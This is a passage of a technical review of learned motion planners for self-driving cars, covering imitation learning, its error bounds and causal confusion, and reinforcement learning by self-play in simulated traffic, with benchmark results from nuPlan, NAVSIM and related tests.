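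There is little evidence for or against the idea that people will exploit cautious self-driving cars. In the model of pedestrians by Pekkanen and colleagues, a car that slows down gives people more reason to think crossing is safe, so a car that brakes whenever someone stands near the kerb will lead some people to cross who would otherwise have waited. They may be responding normally to what looks like an offer to let them cross, without meaning to exploit the car. In Trautman's cafeteria study, people made room for a robot that could hardly have hurt them, which counts against the idea that people cooperate only because they fear a collision. But the robot was a novelty, and people may be less patient with self-driving cars they meet every day on their way to work. Neither study followed the same people for long enough to see whether their habits changed.

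Human drivers also brake for almost anyone who steps into the road, yet most pedestrians still wait for a gap. They do so partly because of law, courtesy and doubt about whether the driver has seen them, and at least the first two reasons would still apply to a driverless car. When the car has priority, its planner can hold its speed for as long as the car could still stop comfortably, and brake only if the other person starts to move. This gives people less reason to test the car than braking at the first sign of a conflict would, and the car can still stop for those who go anyway.

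## Training a planner on recordings of human driving

Diffusion Planner, Flow Planner and most of the other learned planners tested on nuPlan learned to drive by imitation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the network to predict what the human driver did next in each recorded scene. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the goal as

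$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\bigl(\pi_\theta(o_i, c_i),\, a_i\bigr).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $o_i$ is the sensor data, $c_i$ is a navigation command such as "turn left", and $a_i$ is the driver's action. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from that action. It can be a distance or, for planners that choose among tokens, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is now the probability the network gave to the recorded token. The same formula measures a driver's surprise.

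The command tells the network which way to turn, because the same view of a junction can precede a left or a right turn. It doesn't specify whether to go or wait, so the network can still average these two valid answers into a bad one. The loss also doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so a plan that is 30 centimetres from the recorded path gets the same penalty whether the error is towards an empty verge or towards a cyclist.

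### How small errors grow

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the harm that covariate shift can do. Suppose a planner makes $T$ decisions in a drive, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and picks a different action from the human with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that human driving produces. Its expected total penalty then exceeds the human's by at most $\varepsilon T^2$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because the planner has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake at each of the $T$ steps, and that mistake may put it in unfamiliar situations where it gets up to $T$ further steps wrong.

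A 15-second scene at ten decisions a second has 150 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is $0.001 \times 150^2 = 22.5$, out of a maximum possible cost of 150.

Ross and colleagues reduce this with the DAgger algorithm. The learner drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples. The bound becomes $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the bound is $0.001 \times 150 = 0.15$.

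Both figures are upper bounds, not forecasts of how a planner will perform. They aren't quite comparable, because DAgger's $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner got itself into, where a low rate is harder to achieve. $u$ is small only if an expert could recover from the learner's mistake. A good driver needs only a second or so to correct a car that is 20 centimetres off the lane centre, but may be unable to avoid a crash if the car has just pulled out in front of a lorry. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$ and DAgger's advantage disappears.

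DAgger is hard to use on real roads because a partly trained planner has to drive into risky situations while a person labels the correct response. The CAT-K method for traffic models avoids this by using the recorded path in place of those labels.

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the performance gap between a plain copy and the expert can grow in proportion to $T$ rather than quadratically, even with no expert to consult during training. Their proof assumes the $-\ln p$ loss, one network for all time steps, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers don't meet the last condition, and quadratic growth is in general unavoidable when the expert's behavior varies.

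In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reach a more pessimistic result for actions such as steering angles, which a learner can approximate but never match exactly. They construct worst cases in which the error of a smooth, deterministic planner grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system would settle by itself after a disturbance. The result does not necessarily apply to planners that commit to several actions at a time, draw their actions from a diffusion model, or train on data covering a wide enough spread of situations. The cases were built for a proof and don't show that cars behave this way, but they suggest that diffusion planners may have an advantage beyond their ability to represent several manoeuvres.

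### Learning the wrong cause

A network can also predict the driver's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly, but when the network drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake. The planner drives better with the dashboard hidden, even though it has less information.

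A planner trained on recordings can learn to predict the driver's next action from the car's own past motion instead of from the traffic around it. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two networks, identical except that only one received the car's recent path. The network with the path had a lower error on recordings kept back for testing (0.834 against 0.989). When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

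*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes the simplest case, in which a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A planner that always repeats its last action gets every step right except the one where the driver switches from brake to accelerator. On a recording of 300 steps it is 99.7% accurate, but when it drives the car, it never leaves the light. Here $\varepsilon = 1/300$ and $T = 300$, so $\varepsilon T^2 = 300$, and the bound allows for failure at every step.

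In CARLA, Codevilla and colleagues found a closely related problem, which they call the inertia problem. A car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always standing still at the next, so a network that receives the car's speed as input learns not to accelerate when the speed is zero. They had the network estimate the car's speed from the camera image as an extra task, to make it rely more on visual cues such as free space and traffic lights.

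Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the planner's internal representation, and penalised the planner when that network succeeded. This improved performance on simulated robots, but they did not test it on cars. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews this line of work and calls causal confusion a persistent risk. Apart from DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive, each remedy has addressed only one form of the problem.

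### From shifted images to added rewards

Engineers knew about the lack of recovery examples from the start. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, first trained on simulated road images (Pomerleau 1988, *ALVINN*). It later learned from about five minutes of human driving. Pomerleau points out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there. A long straight stretch also makes the network forget how to take curves.

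Pomerleau addressed the first problem by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and correcting the steering direction for each shift. To address the second, the program kept a store of 200 scenes. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten scenes that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The network had five hidden units and drove at up to 20 miles per hour.

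The network still had trouble with rare events. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1992) reports that a four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the network could steer erratically when one appeared. Adding modelled examples of such events to the training data helped. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

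ALVINN only had to follow a road. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) applied the same idea of imitating human drivers to a planner that also had to deal with traffic. The training set held about 60 days of continuous driving by Waymo's expert drivers, but with plain imitation the planner still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

They made four changes:

- For half the examples they hid the car's past motion, so that the network could not learn to stop at a stop sign merely because it was already slowing down.
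- They moved the midpoint of recorded trajectories by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original course.
- They added losses for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. Real recordings contain no collisions, so these losses had little to act on until the altered trajectories supplied some.
- For a random half of the examples they switched off the imitation loss altogether and left only the added losses.

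The version with all four changes passed a parked car in 18 of 20 simulated scenes, while the other versions hit it about half the time. In another 20 scenes that started the car off course, the full version always recovered, and a version with only the first change never did. However, the simpler version stayed closer to the human path than the full version in the open-loop test. The full version also drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners. It could not make U-turns and was sometimes too aggressive in unfamiliar situations.

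Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, also at Waymo, went further and combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their planner, BC-SAC, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

The first term adds up the rewards $R_t$ the planner earns when it drives in simulation, with later rewards counting for less. The second term is ordinary imitation, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the road edge, and it falls as the car gets closer than that. The planner has to learn everything else about good driving from the recordings. Both terms guide it in familiar situations, but in situations missing from the recordings, it relies on the reward.

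The recordings came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate network estimated how likely each ten-second segment was to produce a collision or near miss, and all the methods in the table trained on the 10% with the highest estimates. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. MGAIL also learns by imitation, but it drives in simulation while it trains.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
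|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC fails 38% less often than MGAIL, the best of the imitation methods. Across all scenes, MGAIL does slightly better, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. MGAIL also makes more progress. The combined method therefore helps where recordings are scarce, but drives more slowly. Lu, Fu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovers much of the lost distance with little effect on safety.

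The other road users in this test follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does, which distorts the failure rates. Lu, Fu and colleagues examined 40 of BC-SAC's failures, and in 15 of them another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. This happened in only 6 of 40 failures for MGAIL, so BC-SAC's real advantage may be larger than it appears in the table. Even so, a failure in 2.45% of ten-second segments amounts to about one every seven minutes.

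### What Waymo's scaling study measured

These methods all change what the planner learns from. Another approach is to keep the method simple and use larger networks, more data and more computation. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 MotionLM-type networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. The data came from about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each network received five seconds of history and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. The amount of computation varied more than a hundredfold.

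For the best network at each level of computation $C$, the prediction loss followed

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross. To take invented numbers, suppose a network's loss is 0.2 above the floor and $b = -0.3$. Ten times the computation brings it to 0.1 above the floor, and another tenfold increase to 0.05.

The cause of the floor is still unknown. Part of it may be real unpredictability, since nobody can know whether a pedestrian at the kerb will cross. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data, overlapping training examples and sparse inputs explain most of it. Their networks receive positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights, but not a pedestrian's gaze or a driver's wave. If the sparse inputs are the cause, a richer description of the scene would lower the floor, but more recordings of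 the same kind would not.

The fits also show that the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were around 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, so they can run quickly in a car. Baniodeh and colleagues think the networks may be smaller because most driving is uneventful, and a network needs a great many examples to learn the less common kinds.

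They then trained the networks briefly to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulated scenes, where some of the traffic replayed recordings and some followed a learned model. At each step the planner draws 128 possible trajectories and picks the one with the smallest average distance to the others, minus a bonus for progress. Because it picks one of the 128, it doesn't average them into a path that nobody drove. But the bonus can decide the manoeuvre. If 70 of the trajectories wait, 58 go, and the two groups are 10 metres apart, the planner waits when there is no bonus, because the average distance is 4.5 metres for waiting and 5.5 for going. A bonus of 0.1 metres per metre of progress is enough to make it go. Baniodeh and colleagues set the bonus separately for each network to make them all about equally assertive.

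The number of failed scenes fell as computation grew, on a curve of the same shape and again with a floor. This suggests that within a single design, lower prediction error can be a useful guide to better driving. The nuPlan results seem to contradict this, since the planners that best matched human paths drove worst, but nuPlan compared different designs, while these networks differ only in scale.

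The result is limited evidence about safety, because a scene also counts as failed if the car travels much further or much less far than the human driver did. The number of failed scenes could therefore fall without any change in collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the range of computation is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance.

A planner can also learn from the other cars its sensors record. In one test, ten miles of observing other road users helped about as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver. This could make data from new cities much cheaper, although the test used only recordings from Waymo's own cars.

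### Imitation planners and language models in 2025 and 2026

Imitation planners have closed most of the gap with rule-based planners in nuPlan's replayed traffic, but Flow Planner without refinement still scores well below the rule-based PDM-Closed in traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). On Bench2Drive, TFv6 scored close to PDM-Lite, the rule-based program it learned from.

Unlike a human teacher, a program can demonstrate a recovery from any position, as often as needed, without putting anyone at risk. But it may react to things the learner cannot detect. If the program brakes for a cyclist hidden from the learner's camera behind a van, the learner can only associate the braking with something else, such as the van. Guan and colleagues list this mismatch between the learner and the program among the field's open problems.

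Other recent planners change the training signal. Guan and colleagues describe systems that predict how the scene would develop after each candidate trajectory and choose among them based on these predictions. They also describe training on people's ratings of trajectories. Ratings ease the problem of having only one recorded answer for each scene, because raters can give both waiting and going a good mark.

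Vision-language-action models extend vision-language models to produce driving actions as well as text. According to Guan and colleagues, language can serve these models as extra labelling for the training data, as an instruction, as a teacher for a smaller planner, or as a step in generating the action. Their general knowledge could help in rare cases, since a model trained on text about school buses or flooded roads might respond sensibly to one even if its driving recordings included none.

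Whether it does so while driving is harder to establish. Guan and colleagues stress the difference between a model that answers questions about a scene and one that drives better in a closed-loop test. If the model learns its actions from recordings, it can also learn the same false causes as any other imitation planner. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that models of this type, when used to control robot arms, largely ignore changes in the wording of their instructions. One explanation is that the detailed image outweighs the short instruction. A driving model could similarly describe the school bus correctly but plan a trajectory that doesn't account for it.

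### Would more data fix the rare cases?

The scaling study is the best evidence that scaling up would help. Performance kept improving up to the largest networks, on test scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. An earlier study of 30,000 hours of driving, which Baniodeh and colleagues summarise, also found that performance improved steadily with more data, and especially with a higher share of unusual scenes.

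But even very large datasets contain few examples of rare events. A situation that arises once in 100,000 hours appears four or five times in 447,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 15 hours a day, would encounter it about every two days. The average loss could also keep falling while the planner learned nothing from those few examples, because they barely affect the average.

Which recordings a planner trains on can matter more than how many. When Lu, Fu and colleagues trained plain behaviour cloning on all their recordings, the planner failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes. When they used only the hardest tenth, which had about a sixteenth as many segments, it failed in 5.79%. Using only the hardest 1% raised that rate to 7.66% and the failure rate across all scenes to 6.85%, so a planner still needs plenty of ordinary driving. Codevilla and colleagues found that more of the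 same data can make a planner worse in places it has not trained in, because the variety of the data grows more slowly than the amount.

Adding more recordings is a weaker remedy for causal confusion, because the dashboard light comes on with the brake however many recordings there are. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, some planners with a misleading input caught up with planners without it after many more demonstrations, but others never did.

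More recordings are likely to help with rare events that people routinely handle, such as roadworks and emergency vehicles, because each recording includes a sensible response. They are much less likely to help with situations that careful drivers avoid. For example, a planner needs examples of how to recover after drifting towards a cyclist, but a fleet of good human drivers will hardly ever record one.

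## Training a planner by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic

A planner in a simulator can drift towards a cyclist thousands of times and learn how to recover. To train it this way, engineers have to express good driving as a number that a program can calculate and supply traffic for the planner to practise in. In self-play, copies of the planner make up much of that traffic.

### The training loop

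Each step of training starts with a description of the scene. TerraZero, a planner that Applied Intuition presented in July 2026, uses a description that contains the car's own speed and size, the position of its goal, up to 20 road users within 50 metres and up to 200 nearby pieces of road. The network picks an action from a grid of small changes in acceleration. The simulator then advances the scene by a tenth of a second and calculates a reward, which is higher for better driving.

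Such a simulator represents cars as rectangles and roads as lines, because drawing camera images takes too long. *TerraZero* reports 1.3 million steps a second on one server graphics processor, counting each road user's steps separately. Simulators that draw realistic images produce tens of frames a second.

Most of these planners learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The network produces a probability for each action, and a second output, the critic, estimates the total reward still to come. Suppose that in the unprotected left turn the critic expects 0.8, and the car creeps forward and ends up with 1.1. The difference of +0.3 is the advantage $A$ of creeping forward, and training makes that action more likely in similar scenes. PPO limits the size of each change by maximising

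$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in TerraZero, an action that had a probability of 0.10 gains nothing from rising above 0.12 in one update. The limit is useful because the experience came from the old network. A network that changed a lot at once would drive into situations that this experience does not cover.

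Training discounts later rewards, typically by 1% per step. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ times as much as an immediate one. This creates an incentive to hurry, even if nobody intended it.

### How the reward shapes the driving

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric-car division, gives the full reward for a planner called DriveRL:

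$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Bigl(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Bigr)$$

The penalty for a serious failure, $h_t$, is −1 for a collision. For leaving the road, it has a base of −2 and depends on speed. Either failure sets $d_t$ to 1 and ends the drive. Reaching the goal earns $g_t = 0.5$ once. The six grades $q$ run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, keeping to the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

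A training drive lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, a faultless drive earns 1 for quality and 0.5 for the goal. If the car follows others too closely throughout and gets 0.5 for time to collision, the quality total falls to 0.5, because the grades are multiplied. If they were averaged, the total would be 0.92, and good lane-keeping could offset most of the penalty for tailgating.

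The numbers also set how much risk is worth taking. None of the six grades measures progress, so a car that stands still in its lane can earn about 1. Suppose its only alternative is to drive to the goal with a probability $p$ of crashing halfway. Driving is worth

$$1.5\,(1-p) + (0.5-1)\,p = 1.5 - 2p,$$

which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.25. In most scenes the car can also reach the goal safely, and training favours that option, so DriveRL does not accept such risks routinely. But in a scene with no safe route, this reward would favour a gamble that no human driver should take. At the base values it would also favour hitting a pedestrian over leaving the road to avoid one.

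Gaps in a reward can produce strange behaviour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for touching it. In tests in the CARLA simulator, the planner sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. This caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their training did not.

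Their reward also had no term for letting pedestrians cross. The planner stopped in 39% of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was walking across, the planner usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front. Adding a term for every such rule is hard. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a junction, so they cannot reward it for doing so.

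A benchmark can omit the same traffic rule as a planner's reward. For example, neither the nuPlan score nor DriveRL's reward penalises running a red light. In a separate experiment, *DriveZero* reports that adding a red-light penalty cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% of scenes, counting only those in which the human driver had obeyed the light. But the nuPlan score fell in all six test settings, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so judging by the score alone would favour removing the penalty.

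### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple were the first to demonstrate self-play driving on a very large scale, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their system, Gigaflow, used one network of six million parameters to control up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. Training used no human driving data and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They estimated the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run under $8,000.

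Each simulated driver had its own randomly chosen reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. The network received the weights of the driver it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to handle other drivers without being given their intentions.

Gigaflow also addressed a weakness of imitation learning, which is that rare events barely affect the average loss. On an empty road, the critic predicts the reward well, so the advantage is close to zero. Gigaflow discarded experience with near-zero advantage, up to 80% of the total, and trained on the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

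Without training on nuPlan, the planner scored 93.8 on it in IDM traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed at 92. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other drivers who ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged it at fault in five. These are the developers' own judgements, though they published videos of every case.

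Gigaflow's planner also averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The same neural network controlled the surrounding traffic, so the figure measures how well vehicles driven by that network interact with each other.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system, but on one set of CARLA routes their two planners had driving scores of 29 and 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less experience, none of it on CARLA's maps. The result suggests that another team can't easily reproduce Gigaflow's performance with self-play alone, though it doesn't refute Gigaflow.

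### TerraZero and scenes made to order

Gigaflow's simulated worlds contained moving road users and stationary boxes, but no roadworks or crash sites. TerraZero adds these. It takes only the map from a nuPlan recording and fills it with cars at random positions, parked lorries, pedestrians who step into the road away from crossings, construction zones and groups of crashed vehicles. Some of the other cars follow IDM or a planner similar to PDM-Closed, and copies of the network drive the rest. The traffic lights change independently of each other. The simulator also hides the goal from 30% of the network's cars, so that the network learns to follow the road sensibly without one.

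The planner is small, with about 3.5 million parameters, and learns without human demonstrations. The table gives scores from *TerraZero* on val14, the usual set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, and on InterPlan. SPDM is a version of PDM-Closed with more varied proposals.

| Planner | val14, IDM traffic | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM with 15 proposals (rules) | 92.28 | 42.00 |
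| SPDM with 60 proposals (rules) | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| Gigaflow (self-play) | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero (self-play) | 94.19 | 70.87 |

TerraZero outscores PDM-Closed by two points on ordinary scenes and by almost 29 on InterPlan. On the full InterPlan set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scores 71.31 and Flow Planner scores 61.82. A learned planner therefore leads on both routine and unusual scenes, which reverses the 2023 result.

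There are two reasons to read the InterPlan result narrowly. TerraZero was trained on roadworks, crash sites and jaywalkers, which are the situations InterPlan tests. The result therefore shows that practice works for hazards engineers have thought of, but it is little evidence of how the planner would handle other hazards. The network also takes reward weights as an input, and Applied Intuition set them separately for each benchmark. SPDM, too, does best with a different setting on each test.

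*TerraZero* attributes most of the remaining loss to progress. On the 335 scenes, progress has the lowest component grade, 67.1, while avoiding at-fault collisions has a grade of 95.5. With nuPlan's weights, the shortfall in progress directly accounts for about 10 of the 29 missing points. The planner may lose up to 11 more for driving against oncoming traffic, where its grade is 88.8, perhaps because some obstacles force it into the oncoming lane. The collision grade of 95.5 means that the planner caused a collision in at least about one scene in 22.

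The training transfers well between places. In tests of traffic realism in Singapore, where people drive on the left, a version trained only on US maps scored 0.747 and a version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Both had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lane instead of keeping to one side.

### DriveRL and its camera-only student

DriveRL uses 922,703 recorded scenes, but only to set up the traffic and the goals. Its network of 5.7 million parameters normally controls only the ego vehicle. The other vehicles replay their recorded motion in half of the training simulations and follow IDM in the other half. The simulator makes some cars ahead brake suddenly, at up to 10 m/s², because the recordings contain few emergency stops. Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs.

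While driving, DriveRL can also search before it acts. It takes the network's preferred action and draws up to 63 alternatives from the network's probabilities. It then simulates each for five steps, assuming that other road users keep their current turning rate and acceleration. If no serious failure occurs, the score of an option is

$$S = \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \gamma^{\ell} r_\ell + \gamma^{5}\, V(O_5),$$

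where $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount and $V(O_5)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward after the fifth step. The car switches to an alternative only if it beats the preferred action by more than 0.03, because a smaller difference may be noise. PDM-Closed also simulates its proposals, but it has no critic to estimate what happens after the simulation ends.

| Scenes and traffic | Recorded human path | PDM-Closed | DriveRL | DriveRL with search |
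|---|---|---|---|---|
| val14, replayed | 93.53 | 92.84 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| val14, IDM | 80.32 | 92.12 | 94.25 | 94.53 |
| Hard scenes, replayed | 85.96 | 65.08 | 89.97 | 91.13 |
| Hard scenes, IDM | 68.80 | 75.19 | 89.18 | 89.15 |
| Random scenes, replayed | 94.03 | 90.05 | 94.50 | 95.93 |
| Random scenes, IDM | 75.86 | 91.63 | 95.00 | 95.12 |
| Mean | 83.08 | 84.49 | 93.01 | 93.57 |

The human driver's path is a fair reference only in replayed traffic, where DriveRL scores 0.5 to 4 points higher even without search. DriveRL's lead over PDM-Closed is largest on the hard scenes. However, DriveRL was trained in the same two kinds of traffic that the test uses. Running it in the learned traffic of nuPlan-R would show how much of the lead depends on training in the test's kinds of traffic.

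The ranking of the best planners on val14 means little. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL in 2025 by reinforcement learning with a deliberately simple reward. *DriveZero* reports a score of 93.12 for CaRL in IDM traffic, while *TerraZero* reports 90.60. This 2.52-point difference is larger than the differences between the scores of Gigaflow, TerraZero and DriveRL.

DriveRL needs a list of object positions, so the Xiaomi team used it as a teacher to train DriveZero, a planner that works from cameras. nuPlan stores each recorded moment both as images and as positions. The teacher plans a four-second trajectory from the positions, and the student learns to produce it from four camera views. The student proposes 64 trajectories, and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's. Another part of the network learns to predict each proposal's NAVSIM score, and the car follows the proposal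 with the highest predicted score.

DriveZero scores 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, the same as the human driver. A version trained on 237,000 additional simulated scenes scores 95.3. It beats the human overall because it makes more progress (92.5 against 87.5), but it is less safe. The human has perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, while the student scores 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. The student also learned to choose its trajectories with the benchmark's own formula, an advantage that PDM-Closed had on nuPlan.

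DriveRL was useful as a teacher mainly because it could supply trajectories to several destinations in the same scene, whereas a recording contains only one trajectory. In a comparison with a smaller image network, a student that copied human trajectories scored 93.92 and one that copied DriveRL's scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 when DriveRL also supplied trajectories for the same scenes with a different destination.

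In HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, the version of DriveZero trained on the additional scenes scored 46.6 out of 100 and completed 54.5% of the route on average. This was the best result in the comparison, but it is far from reliable driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes an alternative, Gigapixel, in which the camera-based student itself drives in a simplified visual simulator while a teacher corrects it, as in the DAgger algorithm. Gigapixel scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, and DriveZero without the additional scenes scored 39.4, so these results do not show that either teaching method is better.

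### Conventions that people do not share

In chess and Go, the games that made self-play famous, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent is also safe against anyone else. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that driving is probably not this kind of game. Two drivers who meet at a narrow gap both want to avoid a crash, and several conventions would let them do so. Copies of one planner will settle on a convention that works among themselves, but nothing in self-play ensures that it is the one people use.

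Sisask and colleagues observed something close to this. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. The same network drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the give-way line changed the outcome in only one case, so the planner was evidently using other cues to decide which car went first. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first. If the planner pulled out of the side road expecting that driver to slow down, the two could collide, even though the planner never collided with copies of itself.

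Engineers can reduce the risk by varying the traffic. Gigaflow does this with random reward weights, and TerraZero uses both random weights and rule-based vehicles. *SHRED* (2026) goes further and gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists their own physics, rewards and ways of choosing goals. This variety makes a planner less dependent on any single convention, but it all comes from rewards and rules that engineers wrote, so it may not cover human habits.

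### Anchoring self-play to human driving

The other remedy is to add some human driving to the training. HR-PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024, first trains a network by behaviour cloning and then penalises the self-play planner for departing from it. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a much stronger reference, a token-based traffic model trained on Waymo's full motion dataset. In the version of the penalty in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the training loss becomes

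$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_a \tau(a)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}\Bigr],$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the reference network's probability for action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the planner's and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference yields with probability 0.9 and the planner does too, the penalty is zero. It is 0.37 if the planner yields half the time and 1.76 if it yields only 10% of the time. The planner can still depart from human habits where the reward makes it worthwhile, for example to avoid a crash that the reference would cause.

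Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving cut the share of scenes in which the planner caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%, across 10,000 scenes with replayed human drivers. A CAT-K model trained on 52 days of driving caused a collision in 1.6%. On the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the anchored planners still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8%. The plain self-play planner had a very sparse reward, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An anchor might therefore help a planner less if its reward is detailed, like TerraZero's.

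The anchor made the planner less hasty, among other corrections. The planner trained by plain self-play finished its drives in 38 steps on average, and the anchored version took 64. Its position error relative to the human driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways.

*TerraZero* compares several of these methods as simulated drivers on Waymo's realism test. The table gives the results for vehicles.

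| Method | Use of human driving | Realism | Collision rate | minADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | learns from it directly | 0.766 | 0.060 | 1.47 |
| Plain self-play with PPO | none | 0.710 | 0.038 | 12.73 |
| HR-PPO | anchor | 0.716 | 0.044 | 12.25 |
| SPACeR | anchor | 0.741 | 0.036 | 4.10 |
| TerraZero | none | 0.740 | 0.006 | 6.07 |

HR-PPO's anchor hardly helped here, while SPACeR's clearly improved on plain self-play. TerraZero uses no human driving data, yet it matches SPACeR's realism for vehicles. It scores lower than SPACeR for pedestrians and cyclists (0.688 versus 0.729), so human data may matter more for road users whose habits are harder to write into a reward.

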